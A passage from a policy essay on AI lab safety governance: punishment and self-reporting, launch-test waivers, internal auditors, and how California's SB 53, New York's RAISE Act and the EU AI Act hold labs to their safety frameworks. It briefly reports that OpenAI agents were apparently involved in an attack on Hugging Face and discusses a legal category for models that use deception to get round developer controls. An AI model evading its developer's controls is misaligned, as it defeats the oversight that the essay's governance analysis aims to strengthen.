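Enforcement can also take the form of repair. *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2013) describes an experiment in which someone with a bicycle dropped a bag of oranges in front of pedestrians in Groningen. Seeing order restored apparently made people more likely to help than a clean street alone did. On a clean street, 40% helped pick up the oranges, compared with 64% of those who had just seen a passer-by drop a can and pick it up again, and 82% of those who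 had passed someone sweeping up other people's litter.

If that carried over to a lab, colleagues who watched a team go back and run a test it had skipped might end up more careful than if nobody had skipped it. This is the largest extrapolation in this area, though. Helping a stranger isn't the same as obeying a rule, and each condition had about 50 or 60 people in it. People also came across the oranges roughly 20 metres after passing the sweeper, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until they got home.

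### What punishment does to reporting

The main drawback of punishment is that it gives people a reason to hide what they did. Suppose an engineer accidentally opens a file she had no right to see, and there's a 10% chance that anyone will find out. If she thinks only of herself, she'll report it only if the penalty for being caught hiding it is more than ten times the penalty for owning up. There's a limit to how harshly a lab can punish anyone, so in practice it has to attach almost no penalty to honest reports and get better at detecting the violations people don't report.

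Hidden breaches also make it hard to tell whether enforcement is working. Employers in the United States keep their own injury logs, which OSHA's inspectors often find incomplete. Levine recounts that the agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. The injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, presumably because the plants were recording injuries they had previously left out. He and his colleagues therefore relied on workers' compensation claims instead of the logs. A lab that dismissed someone for a breach and then saw fewer reports of breaches would need a similar independent check, such as its access logs, to know whether staff were breaking fewer rules or just reporting fewer breaches.

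Those fines also show that penalties for concealment can increase reporting. Many safety specialists in aviation and health care try to build this into a "just culture", an idea that the psychologist James Reason did much to popularise. Managers discipline people who knowingly take an unjustified risk, but don't punish honest mistakes. Many versions add coaching for people who took a short cut without appreciating the danger. A lab using this approach would penalise an engineer who switched off a monitor to finish sooner, but not one who opened the wrong file by mistake and said so.

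A common way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. The result is awkward when a rule is visibly unenforced. On Piper Alpha, almost anyone might have left a permit without discussing it, because that was how people worked. The test would therefore excuse the person who did it on the night of the explosion. The blame would move to the managers who had let the practice continue, and a company has to be prepared to discipline them.

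Critics such as the safety researcher Sidney Dekker object that the line between error and violation is a judgment, often made by a manager who already knows the bad outcome and may share the blame. Employees know this, so a promise to tolerate honest mistakes may not reassure them. In the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, Jasmine Wang described an accident that she reported within minutes, while the company described a violation of clear policies. A panel from outside the employee's chain of command could make this judgment more credibly, but no trial found so far has tested whether that makes people report more.

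### Two days before a launch

Suppose a lab's rules forbid it to release a model until outside red-teamers have spent ten days trying to use it for cyberattacks. Two days before the launch, they have had only four days because the lab gave them access late. Following the rule would delay the launch by four days. The lab should usually accept the delay, and staff would learn more from that than from anything else it could do. But suppose the leaders are determined to launch on schedule.

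They could make a silent exception, where the head of the product tells the red-teamers to finish after the launch and nobody writes anything down. A few dozen people who know the test is incomplete see the model go out. In the earlier access-review example, one ignored breach lowered an engineer's confidence from 80% to 63%, and she stopped complying after a second. The red-teamers may conclude that their findings can't affect a launch date. If something goes wrong, it will be hard to establish who made the decision. *Purpose-Driven Compliance* (Root Martinez, 2026) cites behavioural ethics research suggesting that organisations that tolerate small amounts of misconduct can see more serious violations later.

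Or they could record a waiver:

1. An executive who isn't responsible for the launch date makes the decision and signs it.
2. She writes down why the test is late, what the red-teamers haven't yet tried, and why the launch can't wait.
3. The lab releases the model without the ability to run code on other computers, since that is the feature the red-teamers hadn't finished testing.
4. The waiver expires after ten days. If the model hasn't passed by then, the lab withdraws it without a further decision.
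5. Every employee can read the waiver the same day, apart from details that would help an attacker.
6. An internal auditor later checks whether the lab kept to the terms and why the red-teamers got access late.

Suppose the red-teamers finish six days later and report that they can get the model to write working attack code. The lab keeps the code-running feature off while engineers fix the problem, and the model passes on the ninth day. The auditor finds that nobody had been responsible for giving the red-teamers access, so the lab assigns someone that job for every future launch.

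The waiver reassures employees mainly because its safeguard and expiry date burden the lab. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab that takes the rule seriously would respond to a missed test with such a waiver 30% of the time, and a careless lab 10% of the time. An employee who was 80% confident that her lab takes the rule seriously should then become about 92% confident. Now suppose the waiver is only a form, with no safeguard and no consequence when it expires. A careless lab might use it more often than a serious one, say 40% of the time compared with 20%. Her confidence should then fall from 80% to 67%, which is hardly better than after a silent exception.

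NASA's waivers before the Challenger disaster were also signed documents, but Lawrence Mulloy could renew them flight after flight without his superiors knowing. A lab could guard against this by sending the second waiver of any test to its board. Some rules shouldn't allow waivers at all. Once a lab has published a model's weights, for example, a waiver's expiry date is useless because nobody can recall the copies.

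No study found so far has tested a waiver of this kind as a whole. The support for its parts varies a great deal:

| Feature | Nearest evidence | How far it has to stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Decision by someone outside the launch team | Mulloy's power to impose and lift the same constraint | Inferred from one disaster |
| Written reason | OpenAI staff reportedly "guessing where the line is" after the dismissals | Untested |
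| Safeguard that costs the lab something | The calculation above | Untested |
| Automatic withdrawal on expiry | Tompa and colleagues on inspections with penalties | Tested on companies, not on expert staff |
| Visible to all staff | Johnson on press releases; Dur and Vollaard on labels | Tested on companies and householders |
| Review afterwards | Levine and colleagues on inspections | Tested on companies in dangerous industries |
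| Missed test made good in front of colleagues | Keizer and colleagues on the street sweeper | Tested on passers-by, and for helpfulness |

### Auditors and a record of deviations

People who silently make exceptions to a rule won't disclose them, so finding those exceptions is a job for internal auditors who report to the board and whose pay doesn't depend on launches. Judging by the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, many labs have little or no auditing of this kind.

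Johnson, Levine and Toffel calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. A lab's auditors could spend most of their time on the teams that handle the most dangerous models, but they should pick some checks at random so that no team can assume it won't be checked. They should also rely on logs more than on visits, because the effect of being watched wears off quickly. *Out of sight, out of mind*, a hospital study by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, found that staff cleaned their hands about 2.5 times as often near an auditor and went back to normal within an hour or so.

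The lab could then publish a quarterly record of deviations. It would list the number of checks, the breaches auditors found, the breaches staff reported themselves, what the lab did about them, and any waivers still open past their expiry date. The record wouldn't need to name anyone, and it would let staff take into account discipline that is otherwise kept private. Anthropic's 2024 account of its own lapses was a step in this direction, though it included little about consequences.

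Such a record could mislead in its first year, because the number of recorded breaches would probably rise as people began to report them, as recorded injuries did after OSHA's fines. If a lab gave managers bonuses for low numbers, the count would soon fall whether or not people broke fewer rules. The record could also do harm if it showed that the lab rarely acted on breaches. Publishing it would make sense only for a lab that meant to enforce its rules, so staff might find its publication reassuring.

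### From factories to expert staff

The best evidence concerns frequent, visible hazards. A factory has enough injuries for researchers to detect a 9% change, but a lab may make only a few major release decisions a year, and it hopes the disaster its rules are meant to prevent never happens. It therefore can't rely on outcomes to judge whether enforcement works. It would have to count frequent lapses, such as overdue access reviews, monitors switched off and tests unfinished on launch day, and assume that people who are careful about these will also be careful about the rare decisions. The Berlin experiments give some reason to doubt that assumption, because breaches spread mainly to similar rules.

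Expertise may also change how people respond to enforcement. A senior researcher can often argue that a rule doesn't fit her case, and sometimes she'll be right. Inspections and small penalties might insult her, and Tyler's work on legitimacy suggests that she would then comply only where she expected someone to check. Feedback to team leaders is cheap and carries less of that risk. A lab with 26 teams could repeat Zohar and Polachek's trial almost exactly, using access logs instead of the outside audit, and measure the results again after a year.

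## Can governments make labs enforce their own rules?

Governments can turn a lab's own safety rules into legal duties, as California has done. Since January 2026, a large AI company that breaks its published framework also breaks state law. But as of early December, no regulator was publicly known to have penalised a company for this, and California's main lawsuit over an AI safety failure relies on much older laws.

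### From promise to duty

California's Senate Bill 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage, for instance by helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control.

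The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the dangers of using models internally, but the company decides what to promise on each. It can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore break the law by ignoring its own stop rule, but it can legally delete the rule first.

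New York's RAISE Act copies most of this but requires frameworks to be more specific. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

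The European Union's AI Act works less directly. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it promise to write a safety framework, follow it and send it to the European Commission's AI Office. Breaking the framework isn't an offence in itself, but the company then has to show in some other way that it met the Act's requirements.

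| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must publish | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same | Summaries of its framework and model reports where these help to reduce risk |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Signatories promise to |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | The AI Office |
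| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Employees who report breaches | Special protection for staff who handle serious risks | No provisions of its own | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026 |

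The weak point of California's SB 53 is checking whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they write those summaries themselves.

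### What a fine is worth

Gallagher reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with that revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. Revenue has probably grown since then. At a hypothetical $60 billion a year, the maximum fine would equal less than nine minutes of revenue.

A fine's deterrent effect depends on how it compares with the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to increase its revenue by 5%, and skipping a required test would let it launch two weeks earlier. It would gain about $38 million. If it thought it had a 10% chance of paying the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost would be $100,000. Even if the company were certain to be fined, the fine wouldn't deter it. New York's original penalties, which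 were ten times higher, wouldn't have either. They were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones before the state cut them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The European maximum fine is much higher, at $600 million for the same company. That would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it were above about 6%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though, so the real deterrent is weaker.

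The sum leaves out some costs that could be much larger than an American fine. A court could order a company to stop a kind of testing, and recruits and customers could go elsewhere. If a public finding led customers worth 2% of revenue to leave for a year, the company would lose $400 million. A 10% chance of that is an expected loss of $40 million, slightly more than the $38 million gain. Publicity might therefore deter companies more than the fine does, as it seemed to when OSHA sent out press releases about workplace penalties. But no study found so far has measured whether customers leave an AI company because it broke its framework.

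SB 53's fines also apply to the company. An executive who waives a test to meet a launch date pays nothing personally, and neither does an engineer who switches off a monitor. If the law changes their behavior, it will probably be because the company's lawyers start asking for proof that the test took place.

### Protection for employees who report

Employees are the most likely source of evidence that a lab skipped a test. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against "covered employees" who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't need proof. If she sues and shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed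 her anyway.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and what the company has done in response. This ensures that the person who made the report learns whether it had any effect, though other employees may still hear nothing.

SB 53 defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may fall outside the definition. However, SB 53 preserves other employees' rights to report violations under California's general whistleblower law, and because it made breaking a framework illegal, they can report a breach as a violation.

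The special protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety organisations. This gap matters after OpenAI's dismissals in October, since one of the researchers says the company fired him for how he communicated with METR. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Has anyone enforced SB 53?

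No enforcement action under SB 53 has become public so far. The Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex and its complaint about missing risk tiers for later OpenAI models have led to no public finding either way. The attorney general may be investigating them, but his office wouldn't say whether it was looking into the first complaint.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

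In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why the attack arguably fell outside the law. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies only when a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents may have met some of these conditions, but it is much less clear that they met them all. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't tell whether an incident meets such conditions until they have the information a report is supposed to provide.

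Their criticism concerns the duty to report, which is separate from the duty to follow the framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight. If OpenAI broke its framework during the tests, the state could seek a penalty even though the company had no duty to report the attack. Somebody would first have to establish what the framework required of those tests, and OpenAI's wording is open to dispute.

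SB 53 also keeps most of the evidence it collects confidential. Incident reports, summaries of internal risk and reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each give the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. The totals could show how often companies and employees contacted the state, but probably not whether a particular lab got into trouble.

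### The suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The cover of the Attorney General's complaint cites two older state laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law.

In its unfair competition claim, the state argues that OpenAI deceived the public and its customers with promises about monitoring and secure testing. It doesn't have to show that the company broke a particular clause of its framework. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers or interferes with the community at large. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI's business practices are a public nuisance because they could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. A court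 may be reluctant to extend public nuisance law to those practices.

The remedies probably explain the choice. SB 53 caps the fine for a company that breaks its framework. In this suit, Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking civil penalties, an order forcing OpenAI to change its practices, and another making it give up any profits from them. An order to give up profits is a much better deterrent than a fixed fine because the amount grows with the gain. In the early-launch example, it would take away the whole $38 million.

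OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a large state with legal powers has struggled to find out what happened inside a lab. Arnold and Llerena's proposal to give agencies stronger investigative powers would directly address this problem.

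### Who should write the rules?

The case for company-written rules is that nobody else knows enough to write them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), says SB 53 relies on companies to design suitable safeguards and disclose evidence about them, and on government bodies to verify what the companies say. According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so the law's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

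Ball was working at OpenAI by November, but some evidence supports his argument. OpenAI said in August that a framework dating mostly from December 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building. A statute written in 2023 would probably have become just as outdated, and a legislature would have found it harder to replace.

Gallagher objects that companies that write their own rules will end up with the weakest ones. SB 53 strengthens the incentive to write weak rules in one respect, because a precise promise now carries far more legal risk than a vague one. Anthropic's thin compliance document fits this prediction. Companies could therefore appear to comply more fully over the next few years simply because they had promised less.

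Gallagher prefers the model of financial accounting, in which a non-profit board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which a government would set the outcomes it wanted and license competing private bodies to develop ways to achieve them. Companies would presumably prefer the most lenient body, so the scheme would depend on the government being willing to withdraw licences.

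A smaller change could keep much of the flexibility Ball values. The law could require every framework to state a measurable limit, name the person who decides whether a model has crossed it, and specify what must then happen. Companies would still choose their own limits and might choose generous ones, but outsiders could at least see each limit and tell when a model had crossed it.

### Outside assessors and who pays them

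Somebody also has to check whether a company has kept to its framework, and in 2026 labs mostly chose which outsiders could do this. Even unpaid assessors can lack independence. METR and Redwood Research took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they depended on OpenAI for access, and Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

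SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but doesn't require it to hire any. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

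According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois auditor must report on whether the company complied with the law's requirements for frameworks, and the company must provide all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the law sets rules on auditors' competence, on their conflicts of interest and on publishing their reports. But the company still picks the auditor and presumably pays them, so an auditor who hopes for the same contract next year has a reason to be lenient despite the conflict-of-interest rules.

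New York's funding arrangement offers a possible way around this problem. The state will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its new office, so the companies pay but don't choose the officials. A state could fund audits the same way and assign the auditors itself, but none of the three states has done this. Gallagher points out that even a fully independent auditor would achieve little if a company's framework set standards that were easy to meet.

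### A law that nobody enforces

An unenforced law could erode compliance just as unenforced lab rules do. Employees who see their company reinterpret its framework, and then see the state do nothing, have two reasons to think the rule is optional. The law could also make matters worse by reassuring people. A company can say it is confident it complies with SB 53, which sounds more impressive than saying it follows its own policy, even if nobody has checked either claim. MacLean and Behnam thought an empty compliance programme did similar harm at the financial firm they studied.

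It is too early to conclude that this has happened. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the attorney general is willing to enforce SB 53. She thinks a willing attorney general would have a 20% chance of bringing a public case in the law's first year, and an unwilling one a 2% chance. A year without a case should lower her confidence that he is willing to about 45%. If the chances of a case within three years were 60% and 5%, three years without one should lower her confidence to about 30%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a lack of cases from a new regulator is weak evidence at first and stronger evidence later.

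The suit against OpenAI is evidence that California will act against a lab, at least after an attack on another company. A penalty for a breach that hurt nobody would signal enforcement more clearly, even if it cost the company only a few minutes' income.

Employees may also doubt that the state laws will last. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

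California is moving towards stricter rules. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for a stronger SB 53. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that around the start of December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks. A stricter law would give the state more breaches to act on, but if the state still didn't act, employees would see more rules go unenforced.
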